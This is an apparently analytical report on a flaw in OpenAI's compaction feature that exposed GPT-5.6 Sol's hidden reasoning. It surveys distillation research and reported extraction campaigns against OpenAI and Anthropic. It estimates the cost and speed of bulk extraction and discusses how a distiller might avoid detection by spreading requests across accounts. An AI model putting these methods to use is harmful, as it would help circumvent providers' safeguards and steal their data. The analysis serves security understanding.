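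Xint tested only GPT-5.6 Sol. Becker's post refers to frontier OpenAI models in the plural, and others plausibly had the same weakness, since the design error was in the compaction function rather than in anything specific to Sol. But Xint did not check GPT-6 Astra, the newer model OpenAI released in September, and nobody can now test the system as it was before the fix.

Xint also did not claim that the method could reach other people's reasoning. All the traces it recovered came from its own requests, whereas Stolen Thoughts went further and read items from strangers' public logs. This difference matters little to the risk of distillation, because a rival can pay for an account and have the model reason about whatever problems the rival chooses.

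### The fix and the bounty

Becker writes that OpenAI confirmed the flaw and fixed it on 23 October. Customers did not have to change their own software. OpenAI did not disclose what the fix was, and Mascellino notes that Xint's post contained no statement from OpenAI, so nearly everything publicly known about the incident comes from Xint. The bounty is some confirmation that the flaw was real, since OpenAI is unlikely to have paid for a method that didn't work. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 November OpenAI published further defences against the extraction of reasoning.

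Xint found the flaw in August, and it stayed open for at least another 53 days. Part of the idea was public for the last 15 of those days, because Xint published its GhostCompact post on 8 October, after OpenAI had fixed the billing error. That post did not mention hidden reasoning, but anyone who had also read the Stolen Thoughts paper could have combined the two. According to The Hacker News, it is not known whether anyone used the method before OpenAI closed the flaw.

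OpenAI paid Xint $6,000, ten times the $600 it had paid for GhostCompact. In November, shortly after Xint's award, OpenAI raised its maximum bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Xint's reward was about 3.5% of the new maximum.

The size of the reward suggests that OpenAI did not class the flaw among its most serious. That would be reasonable if the main concern was harm to customers, because Xint had not shown that it could read their data or take over their accounts. But the reward is a poor guide to what the flaw might have been worth to a competitor, because bounty programmes don't usually try to match what a buyer would pay. A company that wanted Sol's reasoning as training data would have valued the method by the number and cost of the good traces it could collect.

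Mascellino points out that Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it had extracted. Xint's statement that the flaw allowed large-scale distillation rests on its own demonstration that the traces could be extracted and on the claim, taken from earlier work, that such traces make better training data than answers do.

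## How much more does a student model learn from raw reasoning?

Unlike Xint, OpenAI has trained student models on its own reasoning traces. Its experiment, published in November 2026, compared learning from full reasoning with learning from summaries. Students trained on full reasoning did better on hard security tasks, provided they could write at length. In most open research, students also learn more from raw reasoning, though often only modestly more than from a good summary.

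### OpenAI's experiment

According to 日本時事新聞, the teacher was an "Astra-class" model, which presumably means one about as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had it do programming tasks and defensive cybersecurity work. It then trained two students from the same starting model, one on reasoning summaries and the other on raw reasoning, and gave both light reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

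OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in software that browsers use. Bollwerk's *ExploitBench*, a commentary from a security firm, describes 16 checkpoints in five tiers, so a model can earn credit for completing part of an attack.

OpenAI also varied the reasoning budget, meaning how much a student could write during a test, which it counted in weighted tokens. At the largest budget, about 520,000, the scores were:

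| Benchmark | Stage | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on raw reasoning (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

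The student trained on raw reasoning did better in all four comparisons. But reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the choice of training text. On both benchmarks, the student trained on summaries did better after reinforcement learning than the other student did before it.

After a small amount of reinforcement learning, the summary student rose from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro. Reinforcement learning rewards successes that a model already produces occasionally, so a small amount is unlikely to have taught the whole skill from nothing. More likely, the student already had much of the skill and needed practice in using it. If so, the almost ninefold gap before reinforcement learning greatly overstates the difference in what the two students knew. A serious rival would add reinforcement learning anyway, so the scores after it are more relevant. By then, the summary student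 scored 73% as high as the other student on ExploitBench and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro.

Neither student came close to OpenAI's own model. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, as reported in The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). The student that learned from full reasoning scored 36%. The comparison is rough because the tests may have differed in their budgets or tools.

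### Why the summary student won on a small budget

After reinforcement learning, the raw-reasoning student lost its lead when OpenAI restricted both students to smaller token budgets. At about 16,000 weighted tokens, the summary student scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the raw-reasoning student scored 13.6%. Raising the budget about 32-fold, to 520,000, added 8 points to the summary student's score and 22 points to the raw-reasoning student's.

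The most likely explanation is that student models copy the length of the reasoning they are trained on. A student trained on long traces also writes long traces, and may run out of tokens before making useful progress. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that distillation can encourage students to reproduce long and unnecessary reasoning. A student trained on summaries reaches an answer in fewer tokens, but benefits less from a larger token budget.

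*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) found a similar reversal and traced it to a limit on answer length. The researchers trained students on either raw or shortened traces, then let every student write up to 8,192 tokens per question. After training on raw traces from the wordier of two teachers, the student Llama-3.1-8B hit this limit on 6% to 15% of questions, mostly long mathematical problems. There, shortened traces gave better results in mathematics, with scores of 70.2% against 67.1% in one comparison. But students that stayed well below the limit did better in mathematics with raw traces.

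The reversal in OpenAI's results could have other causes. For example, if OpenAI ran reinforcement learning with a large token budget, the training may have rewarded the raw-reasoning student for strategies that need a large budget. The difference at 16,000 tokens is also only 4.4 points, which could partly be chance. OpenAI could test the length explanation by counting how many of each student's attempts reached the token limit.

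The reversal matters more for some uses than others. Someone trying to break into a valuable system can afford to let a model write half a million tokens, but a company selling a cheap chatbot can't do that for every request and might get a better product by training on the summaries.

### Missing comparisons

OpenAI used one class of teacher and one starting model, and it plans further tests with other students and training procedures. The choice of student could matter a lot. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which small students learned better from short solutions and did not always gain from the strongest teacher. A smaller starting model might therefore have benefited less from OpenAI's raw reasoning, or done worse with it.

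日本時事新聞 gives no score for the starting model without distillation, so it is hard to say how much the student learned from the raw reasoning. If the starting model would have scored 20% on ExploitBench after the same reinforcement learning, the summaries added 6 points and the raw reasoning added 16, more than twice as much. If it would have scored only 5%, the gains were 21 and 31 points, and the raw reasoning added about 1.5 times as much as the summaries.

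Raw reasoning is also much longer than a summary, so if OpenAI's students trained on the same tasks, the one given raw reasoning had far more text to learn from. That comparison is fair for a rival that pays for each task and wants to know which record to keep. But we can't tell from it whether the extra text was better or there was just more of it. Training a second student on summaries of enough additional tasks to match the amount of text would help separate the two explanations.

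The comparison I would most want to see is with a student trained on the raw reasoning of an open model.

A rival can already get raw reasoning legitimately elsewhere, so the risk to OpenAI depends on how much its own traces add. The experiment doesn't measure this, because it compares OpenAI's raw reasoning only with OpenAI's summaries.

A single score can also mislead because a student's performance can change sharply during training. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a student on the raw reasoning of Anthropic's Fable 5 and tested its coding at five points during training. Its score on one benchmark fell from 66% to 34%, then recovered to 65%. Repeating the test at the low point gave the same result, so the student really had got worse. If Wang had stopped training there, Fable 5's reasoning would have looked like poor training data.

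Finally, OpenAI was measuring the value of reasoning traces that it keeps secret, an experiment few others could have run. It published the results under a heading about "the importance of protecting exact reasoning traces", and it wants governments to act against distillation, so it benefits from a large gap. But it also published the reversal, which weakens its case.

### Students of open models

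DeepSeek made independent research much easier in January 2025, when it released R1 with its reasoning visible. It had used R1 to write about 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and corrections, and filtered them for correctness and readability. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *The Trace Is the Teacher* that DeepSeek then used supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, on Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The students became much better at competition mathematics. Rodriguez says the 7-billion-parameter student began to check its own work, although nobody had directly trained it to. R1's traces are full of such checks, so imitation seems enough to explain this.

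*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, from the OpenThoughts project, gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. The project trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples written by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The student's score rose from 8% to 53% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 25% to 54% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

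These are large gains, but the students learned from reasoning and answers together. To find out what the reasoning contributed, researchers have to remove or shorten it and train again.

### Shortened and missing reasoning

Griot and colleagues did this on a large scale. Their two teachers each produced about 283,000 correct traces on mathematics, science, medicine and common-sense questions. Two other models then rewrote the traces at between 9% and 21% of their original length, with instructions to keep the essential steps and insights. For one student, Qwen3.5-9B, trained by a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, the overall results were:

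| Training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning and answer | 86.2 |
| Reasoning cut to about 14% of its length, and answer | 83.0 |
| Reasoning cut to about 9% of its length, and answer | 81.5 |
| Answer alone | 78.1 |

Raw reasoning gave the highest overall accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. It beat the better of the two shortened versions by about 2 to 8 points. This is good evidence that shortening loses something useful, but also that a short version can preserve most of the benefit.

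The shortened traces are an imperfect stand-in for OpenAI's summaries. Griot and colleagues asked for the steps a solver would need, whereas OpenAI writes its summaries for users, so a student might learn less from the summaries than from shortened traces of the same length. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained students on commercial models' summaries and found that the students still gained "nontrivial capability".

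Removing the reasoning altogether can appear to hurt a student model much more. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a small Qwen student scored 74.9% on school mathematics problems after training on full traces and 6.1% after training on answers alone. On a harder set, the scores were 44.2% and 10.4%.

Some of that difference probably comes from damage done by the training. A student that sees only answers learns to answer immediately, and may stop writing out steps it could already manage. Griot and colleagues saw different damage when they retrained all of Qwen3.5-9B's parameters on answers alone. Its accuracy dropped to 55%, and on almost every question it kept generating text until it hit the token limit. A competent rival would notice such a failure and change the training, so comparisons with these damaged students overstate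 the value of the missing reasoning.

OpenAI's tasks were closer to an agent's work, and a record of that work contains many useful steps even without the reasoning. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes students that learned to carry out tasks on websites. The student trained on the teacher's full reasoning succeeded on 41.5% of tasks. Removing the reasoning lowered this to 33.6%, or about 81% as many, presumably because the student could still learn from the teacher's actions. That 81% is close to the 73% and 80% that OpenAI's summary student achieved, although that student had summaries to help it.

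The web agent did worse when trained on shortened reasoning than on none. Success fell to 31.0% when the researchers kept only the first 500 characters of each passage, and to 26.8% when they kept 250. They suggest the student learned to stop mid-thought. A rival with damaged or incomplete traces might therefore do better to discard the reasoning or have a model rewrite it.

### Whether the content matters or the form

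A student can benefit from a small number of traces. The s1 dataset, which the Stanford group built from Gemini's visible reasoning, has only 1,000 carefully chosen problems. The OpenThoughts project found that its own data gave better results than s1.1, a later version of s1, and that accuracy continued to rise with much larger datasets. A thousand examples can't contain much of the mathematics a model needs, so they may work mainly by teaching the student to reason longer and more carefully with what it already knows.

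*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training students on wrong solutions. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems; 22,222 reached the right answer and 25,778 did not. Students trained only on the wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained only on the right ones, and improved 94.7% as much over the untrained models.

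In another test, Yu and colleagues trained students only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. These students improved about as much as students trained on a random selection, even though they had few new answers to learn. The researchers conclude that distillation mainly teaches habits of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a long argument going. The earlier *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) is consistent with this, as it found no extra benefit from removing wrong paths or calculation errors from traces.

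However, a solution with a wrong final answer may still be mostly right. One arithmetic slip can make the answer wrong and still leave dozens of correct steps for the student to copy. The experiment shows that students can learn from solutions containing errors, but not that they would learn equally well from nonsense in the right format. The teacher was also a small model with little knowledge that the students lacked. A frontier model's reasoning about a security flaw may include techniques that are new to its student.

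Griot and colleagues' results suggest that content does matter in some subjects. When their three larger students learned from one of the teachers, shortening the traces lowered scores most in medicine, by 4.7 to 8.5 points, and least in science, by 1.4 to 4.0. Griot and colleagues attribute the larger drop in medicine to the drug names, doses and other facts in medical traces, which a shorter version has to leave out.

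Yu and colleagues compared training sets whose solutions averaged 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the set with the longest solutions produced the best student models. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were common in that set. This suggests that its solutions included trial and error, which official summaries tend to remove.

If a student mostly learns form, raw reasoning in general is valuable, but OpenAI's is easier to replace. The traces of R1 and QwQ, which anyone can read, also show how to doubt a result and start again. Wang found that a Qwen student coded better when trained on a Qwen-style reconstruction instead of Fable 5's own reasoning, although this was a single run and Wang offers the method as a service.

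A rival can't assume that a stronger model's traces will produce a better student. The OpenThoughts project found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though it scored lower on the benchmarks. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* found that R1 was the better teacher, perhaps because the paper used different data or a different version of QwQ.

### Which tasks benefit most

Becker's claim that raw reasoning makes much better training data than final answers is strongest for problems that take many steps, such as competition mathematics, where it seems right. It is weakest for questions that depend on knowing a fact. The OpenThoughts student trained on more than a million traces and still declined slightly on Humanity's Last Exam, so more reasoning of the same kind would probably not have helped.

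Raw reasoning has a smaller advantage over summaries. It was usually a few points on the mostly short problems that Griot and colleagues used. OpenAI's results suggest that the advantage grows on long security tasks, to about 8 to 10 points after reinforcement learning, which is roughly a quarter to a third more than the score of the student trained on summaries. That is plausible, because a long task offers more chances to go wrong and a summary includes little about how the teacher recovered. But the evidence for this larger advantage is one company's experiment with one starting model, and the advantage appears only when the student can write at great length.

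The traces would therefore be most useful to a rival building an expensive agent for hard technical work. They would be less useful to a rival that wanted a fast, cheap model or already had plenty of reasoning from open models.

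## Could the flaw have supplied distillation on a large scale?

Xint said in its announcement that the flaw "allowed for the large-scale distillation" of state-of-the-art models. That claim requires that an outsider could read OpenAI's raw reasoning, collect it in bulk, and train a useful student model on it. Xint demonstrated only that an outsider could read the reasoning. A rough estimate suggests that bulk collection was also affordable, at around half a million dollars for a very large set. It is much less certain that a rival could have finished before OpenAI noticed.

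### What Xint demonstrated

Xint recovered Sol's reasoning on its own puzzles and published token counts for one run. This shows that the reasoning was readable, although the doubts about exact wording discussed earlier remain. It is only weak evidence that someone could extract reasoning on a large scale, because a method that works on a few short puzzles may fail or attract attention when repeated hundreds of thousands of times.

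"Allowed for" could also suggest that somebody had already distilled a model this way. The press was more careful. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, wrote that the flaw was "potentially making it cheaper" to distill a rival's AI, and The Hacker News called the method "a demonstration rather than an attack seen in the wild". It is not known whether anyone besides Xint used it.

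There is better evidence of bulk extraction through the earlier flaw. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 reasoning items, about 40% as many as the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. But other people's requests had already produced those items, so the researchers paid only to decode them. A distiller who wanted Sol's reasoning on chosen problems would first have had to pay to generate it.

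### What the traces would have cost

In Xint's published run, each token of reasoning led to about 1.5 tokens in the compaction item and another 1.5 in the text that an older model read out. Becker writes that OpenAI billed a directly requested compaction like any other request, charging for the history as input and the compaction item as output. With the September 2026 rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*, that gives the cost of recovering a million tokens of reasoning:

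| Step | Million tokens billed | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol writes the reasoning | 1 | $20 | $20 |
| Sol reads it during compaction | 1 | $4 | $4 |
| Sol writes the compaction item | 1.5 | $20 | $30 |
| GPT-4.1 reads the item | 1.5 | $2 | $3 |
| GPT-4.1 writes out the text | 1.5 | $8 | $12 |
| Total | | | $69 |

For N traces with an average length of L tokens, the cost in dollars is therefore:

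Cost = N × L × 69 / 1,000,000

Xint's 405-token example costs about 3 cents. A distiller would probably want harder problems and longer traces, so 10,000 tokens seems a reasonable average. That is close to the average of the longest training set that Yu and colleagues compared. The table also gives a shorter and a longer average, because nobody has published how long Sol's reasoning typically is on the problems a distiller would choose.

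| Average trace | 1,000 traces | 800,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | $138 | $110,400 |
| 10,000 tokens | $690 | $552,000 |
| 20,000 tokens | $1,380 | $1,104,000 |

A student could have afforded the smaller set. The larger one would have been expensive, but still within the budget of a company training its own frontier model.

This estimate makes several assumptions:

- Every attempt succeeds the first time, and every trace is worth keeping.
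- OpenAI counts the decrypted reasoning as input at its full length, and the compaction step does no extra reasoning that OpenAI bills for.
- The ratio of 1.5 holds for long traces. A single 405-token example may not represent them.
- The question, the instructions and the final answer cost nothing. If the question and answer were 500 tokens each, they would add about 1.2 cents to a trace that costs 69 cents.

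The ratio doesn't affect the cost very much. If the extra tokens in Xint's run were mostly fixed overhead, the ratio for long traces would be close to 1, and the larger set would cost $432,000. A ratio of 2 would raise that to $672,000. Average length matters much more, because doubling it doubles the cost.

Sol's prices also fell while the flaw was open. According to *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Sol had cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) dates the cut to 21 August. At the old prices, the larger set would have cost $760,000, but the lower prices applied for most of the period in which the flaw is known to have been open.

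GPT-6 Astra cost more, at $10 for input and $50 for output. If the flaw also affected Astra, which Xint did not test, 800,000 of its traces would have cost about $1.2 million.

Of the $552,000, $160,000 pays for Sol to write the reasoning, which customers pay for even when it is hidden. Extracting the text adds $392,000, making a readable trace about three and a half times as expensive as a hidden one. For the same money, a rival could have had Sol solve roughly 2.8 million problems and trained on the answers and summaries. Raw reasoning teaches a model more per problem, but not obviously more per dollar. Nothing published about OpenAI's experiment with student models compares students trained at equal cost.

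The estimate also leaves out the cost of finding 800,000 suitable problems, checking the answers and training the student model. A rival using traces from an open model would have faced similar costs.

### How quickly a rival could have collected them

OpenAI limits how many tokens a customer can process per minute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists limits from 500,000 tokens a minute for the lowest tier of customers to 40 million for the highest. The limits for reading out the text, listed in OpenAI's *GPT-4.1*, run from 30,000 to 30 million tokens a minute.

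With an average of 10,000 reasoning tokens, the larger set would have put about 28 billion tokens through Sol and 24 billion through GPT-4.1, counting both input and output. The slower of the two would have set the pace:

| GPT-4.1 limit (tokens per minute) | 1,000 traces | 800,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier, 30,000 | 17 hours | 556 days |
| Second-highest tier, 2 million | 15 minutes | 8 days |
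| Highest tier, 30 million | 1 minute | 13 hours |

These are minimum times, because no customer runs at the limit continuously and Sol takes time to solve hard problems. Even so, rate limits would have stopped only a small customer from collecting the larger set. OpenAI raises a customer's tier automatically as its usage and spending grow, so a distiller with half a million dollars to spend would soon have left the lowest tier.

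The limit on the length of a single reply might have been more of a nuisance. GPT-4.1 can write at most 32,768 tokens in one reply, which at Xint's ratio is enough for a trace of about 21,800 tokens. GPT-4o's limit of 16,384 is enough for about 10,900. Sol can write up to 128,000 tokens, so its longest traces, which may be the most valuable, would not have fitted in one reply from either older model. Xint's example was too short to test this.

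The flaw stayed open for at least 53 days after Xint found it. It may have existed earlier, but a rival would have had little reason to use it until OpenAI blocked the simpler Stolen Thoughts method in August. The flaw would therefore have been especially useful for about two months, and a rival would have had to discover it independently in that time.

### Whether OpenAI would have noticed

Collecting 800,000 traces would have taken at least 2.4 million requests. In a joint advisory, the US NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from several American developers' models, over millions of requests since late 2024. A single rival using Xint's method would have had to send a number of requests of the same order of magnitude in two months, all to one developer's models.

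Activity like this can stand out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts in three campaigns differed from normal use. OpenAI also detected the extraction campaign that began in July, although it did not announce this until the end of September.

A distiller using Xint's method on a large scale would have repeatedly compacted short conversations and gotten back items longer than the reasoning that went in. This would have been unusual, because customers normally compact very long conversations and get back much shorter results. OpenAI could have looked for that pattern across all its customers, but whether it did is not public.

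Banning accounts would have slowed a rival but might not have stopped it. The agencies describe companies that spread their requests over several providers and routes, and switch automatically when one is blocked. A ban also does not recover what the customer has already collected. If OpenAI had taken a week to notice a distiller working at the second-highest tier's limit, the distiller could already have collected most of the larger set. A more cautious distiller would have attracted less attention but might not have finished before the flaw was fixed.

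Detection therefore seems a more serious obstacle than price, at least for the larger set of traces. Requests for a thousand traces could have passed for a day's work by an ordinary developer.

### Errors in long traces

Longer traces are more likely to contain copying errors. Suppose, for illustration, that copying introduces an average of one error per 10,000 tokens. A 405-token trace then has a 96% chance of having no errors, but a 10,000-token trace has only a 37% chance. Xint's example could therefore look perfect even if most long traces contained a mistake.

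Most such mistakes would hardly matter for training, because student models learned well even from solutions with wrong answers. It would be worse if the model stopped halfway or started summarising. A distiller could catch many of these failures by checking the length of the recovered trace. OpenAI reports the number of tokens in the original reasoning, and a trace much shorter than that is probably incomplete.

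Discarding bad traces would have raised the cost moderately. If one in five had been unusable, 800,000 good ones would have cost $690,000 instead of $552,000. A much higher failure rate on long traces would have raised the cost far more, and Xint has not published a failure rate.

### Whether GhostCompact would have made it cheaper

GhostCompact, the billing error that Xint also found in August, was a separate flaw. OpenAI fixed it on 21 September, so both flaws were open for at least about three weeks.

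The error affected compaction that starts automatically during a request. OpenAI billed the full input if the model wrote a message immediately after compaction, but only the tokens after the compaction if the model called a tool instead. As a result, OpenAI billed about 200,000 tokens as 300 in Xint's test. Becker reports that the amount matched OpenAI's record of the account's usage.

Customers could trigger the error by accident, since agents often call a tool right after compaction. Some popular agent software, including OpenClaw, compacted automatically by default. Some customers were probably getting a large discount without knowing it.

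Xint found that GhostCompact made compaction 20 to 200 times cheaper, but there are two reasons why this saving doesn't apply to the whole cost of extracting reasoning. If it did, the $552,000 set would cost between about $2,800 and $27,600, which would be alarming.

First, compaction accounts for only $34 of the $69 in the estimate, so GhostCompact could have cut the bill by roughly half at most. A distiller would still have had to pay for Sol to write the reasoning and for GPT-4.1 to read it out, which would have cost $280,000 for the larger set.

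Second, Xint measured those savings on conversations of at least 100,000 tokens that shrank to 5,000 or fewer. At Sol's prices, reading the input normally accounts for at least 80% of the cost of such a compaction, and the billing error removed nearly all of that. For a reasoning trace, reading is only about 12% of the cost, and writing the item is the rest. The billing error occurred with inputs of every size, so compacting a short trace might have saved some money, but Xint's figures don't show how much.

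There is no report that anyone combined the two flaws. Xint extracted Sol's reasoning by requesting compaction directly, which OpenAI billed correctly. The extraction could have benefited from GhostCompact only if it also worked with automatic compaction.

GhostCompact might have been more useful to a distiller who didn't need hidden reasoning. Xint's code-scanning tool used compaction to do other work at an average of one-fortieth of the normal cost. In principle, a rival could have collected ordinary model outputs at a similar discount. However, that average came from scanning whole codebases, and the saving on short questions would probably have been smaller.

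### Whether the traces would have trained a useful student

Xint did not train a student model, so the best support for this part of its statement is the experiment OpenAI published a month later. However, OpenAI used its own original traces and an Astra-class teacher instead of Sol.

Copies obtained through compaction would probably be of some use, since the published example doesn't read much like a summary. It is harder to guess how much worse they would be than the originals, especially for long traces. OpenAI could find out by training one student model on original traces and another on copies made with the old version of compaction.

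## Are rivals trying to take hidden reasoning, and does it help them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported organised attempts to extract their models' hidden reasoning, and both blame Chinese competitors for at least some of them. Nothing published links these attempts to Xint's compaction method. The reports are fairly convincing evidence that rivals want this text and have obtained some of it. It is much harder to tell whether the text has improved their models, partly because the same companies also collected ordinary answers and used American models to grade their own.

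### The July campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed its case on 30 September 2026. The operators used the replay flaw to get the model to write out its encrypted reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. The activity grew, and on 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation that day.

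These figures are for attempts, and Johnson does not report how many succeeded. If every prompt on the two peak days had produced a complete trace, the operators would have had 16,000 traces. That is 2% of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its student models, but 16 times the size of the Stanford group's s1 dataset. That many traces would have been enough to influence how a student model reasons, though it is a small dataset for a company training a frontier model.

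The average user sent only four prompts on those two days. A single operator may have spread the work over thousands of accounts to avoid notice. Green had described replay publicly in May, so many of the users may instead have been unconnected. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. A little of the early activity could have been research, because Panfilov and colleagues ran their own tests in early July.

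OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It published no evidence and told Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further details "for security reasons". OpenAI can see payment details and network addresses that outsiders can't, so it may have good grounds, but for now its own statement is the only public support for the attribution. Some coverage went further than OpenAI. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, summarised the disclosure as an accusation that Moonshot had carried out wide-scale distillation to improve its models, without mentioning that OpenAI had linked only part of the activity to the company.

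CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, and Johnson reports no reply. The closest thing to a response came two months earlier, from a Moonshot employee addressing a different accusation. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make its new model, Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic post by the employee, Randy Xian, saying that since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

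Xian has a point about Fable, because two weeks is far too short to train a model like K3 from scratch, although it might be long enough for a final round of fine-tuning. But Moonshot could have used older Claude models for months before that, and Xian doesn't address those models. The post also comes from one employee and is not a company statement.

The activity against OpenAI peaked at least nine days after K3's launch, so whatever the operators collected at the peak can't have helped train the version that Moonshot released, though it could have helped train a later one.

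### What Anthropic said three companies took

Anthropic had made similar accusations in February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Hidden reasoning was a small part of this alleged activity.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and sought ordinary outputs, mainly examples of Claude writing code and using tools. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

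Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered a wider range of skills, including data analysis and operating a computer. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic did not say how often this worked.

DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at about 150,000 exchanges. Some of its prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind that answer and write it out step by step. This produces a plausible explanation composed afterwards, rather than Claude's hidden reasoning, and it probably contains fewer of the wrong turns that make raw reasoning useful.

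DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader. The student model attempts a task, Claude scores the attempt against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Hiding the grader's reasoning, even perfectly, would not stop this, because the student learns from the scores and doesn't have to imitate the grader's text.

Anthropic described its evidence in more detail than OpenAI later did. It said request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, that it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fit the company's public product plans. Outsiders still can't examine the records. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

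In June, Anthropic added Alibaba to the list. According to Asia Times, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" that other countries were climbing. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well.

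### The seven campaigns in Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What it took, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning that Claude wrote out in its visible replies |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Hidden reasoning, recovered by replay, and ordinary answers |
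| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Hidden reasoning, recovered by replay, and ordinary answers |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, plus help with cleaning data and grading |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Ordinary answers and gradings |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Other people's conversations with Claude, bought from resellers |
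| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Probably conversations passing through its own resale service |

The clearest reports of rivals obtaining hidden reasoning concern Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic says both companies built systems to recover Claude's encrypted reasoning by replay. It does not say how many traces they recovered.

The exchange counts are a poor substitute for that missing number. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presenting the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly kept at least some of these exchanges for training, but it may have used others only to give customers a better model's answers. DeepSeek allegedly also forwarded requests secretly, from some people using its models through coding tools, and passed off the replies as its own.

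Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest, and it didn't need replay. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in the part of the reply that customers can read. Unlike the explanations DeepSeek requested in February, this text came before the answer and could help Claude reach it. But it may differ from what Claude would have written in its hidden reasoning.

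Anthropic says Alibaba used these transcripts to help train three versions of Qwen. A provider can't normally see what a customer does with a model's output, but Alibaba had also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, so Anthropic may have seen parts of the system that processed the transcripts. SenseTime went further and had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs.

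Another problem with counting exchanges is that some improve existing training examples instead of adding new ones. In ten days in June, Zhipu used 770,609 exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already captured. The phone maker Xiaomi sent its own users' conversations and coding sessions to Claude to produce better replies, and also had Claude judge the quality of some answers.

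Anthropic says Zhipu also pursued a dangerous skill directly. By its account, Zhipu's researchers built hacking exercises before releasing GLM-5.3, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Fable but gave up because its safeguards interfered. If this account is right, restricting a model's answers can divert a distiller, at least until it finds a less restricted model.

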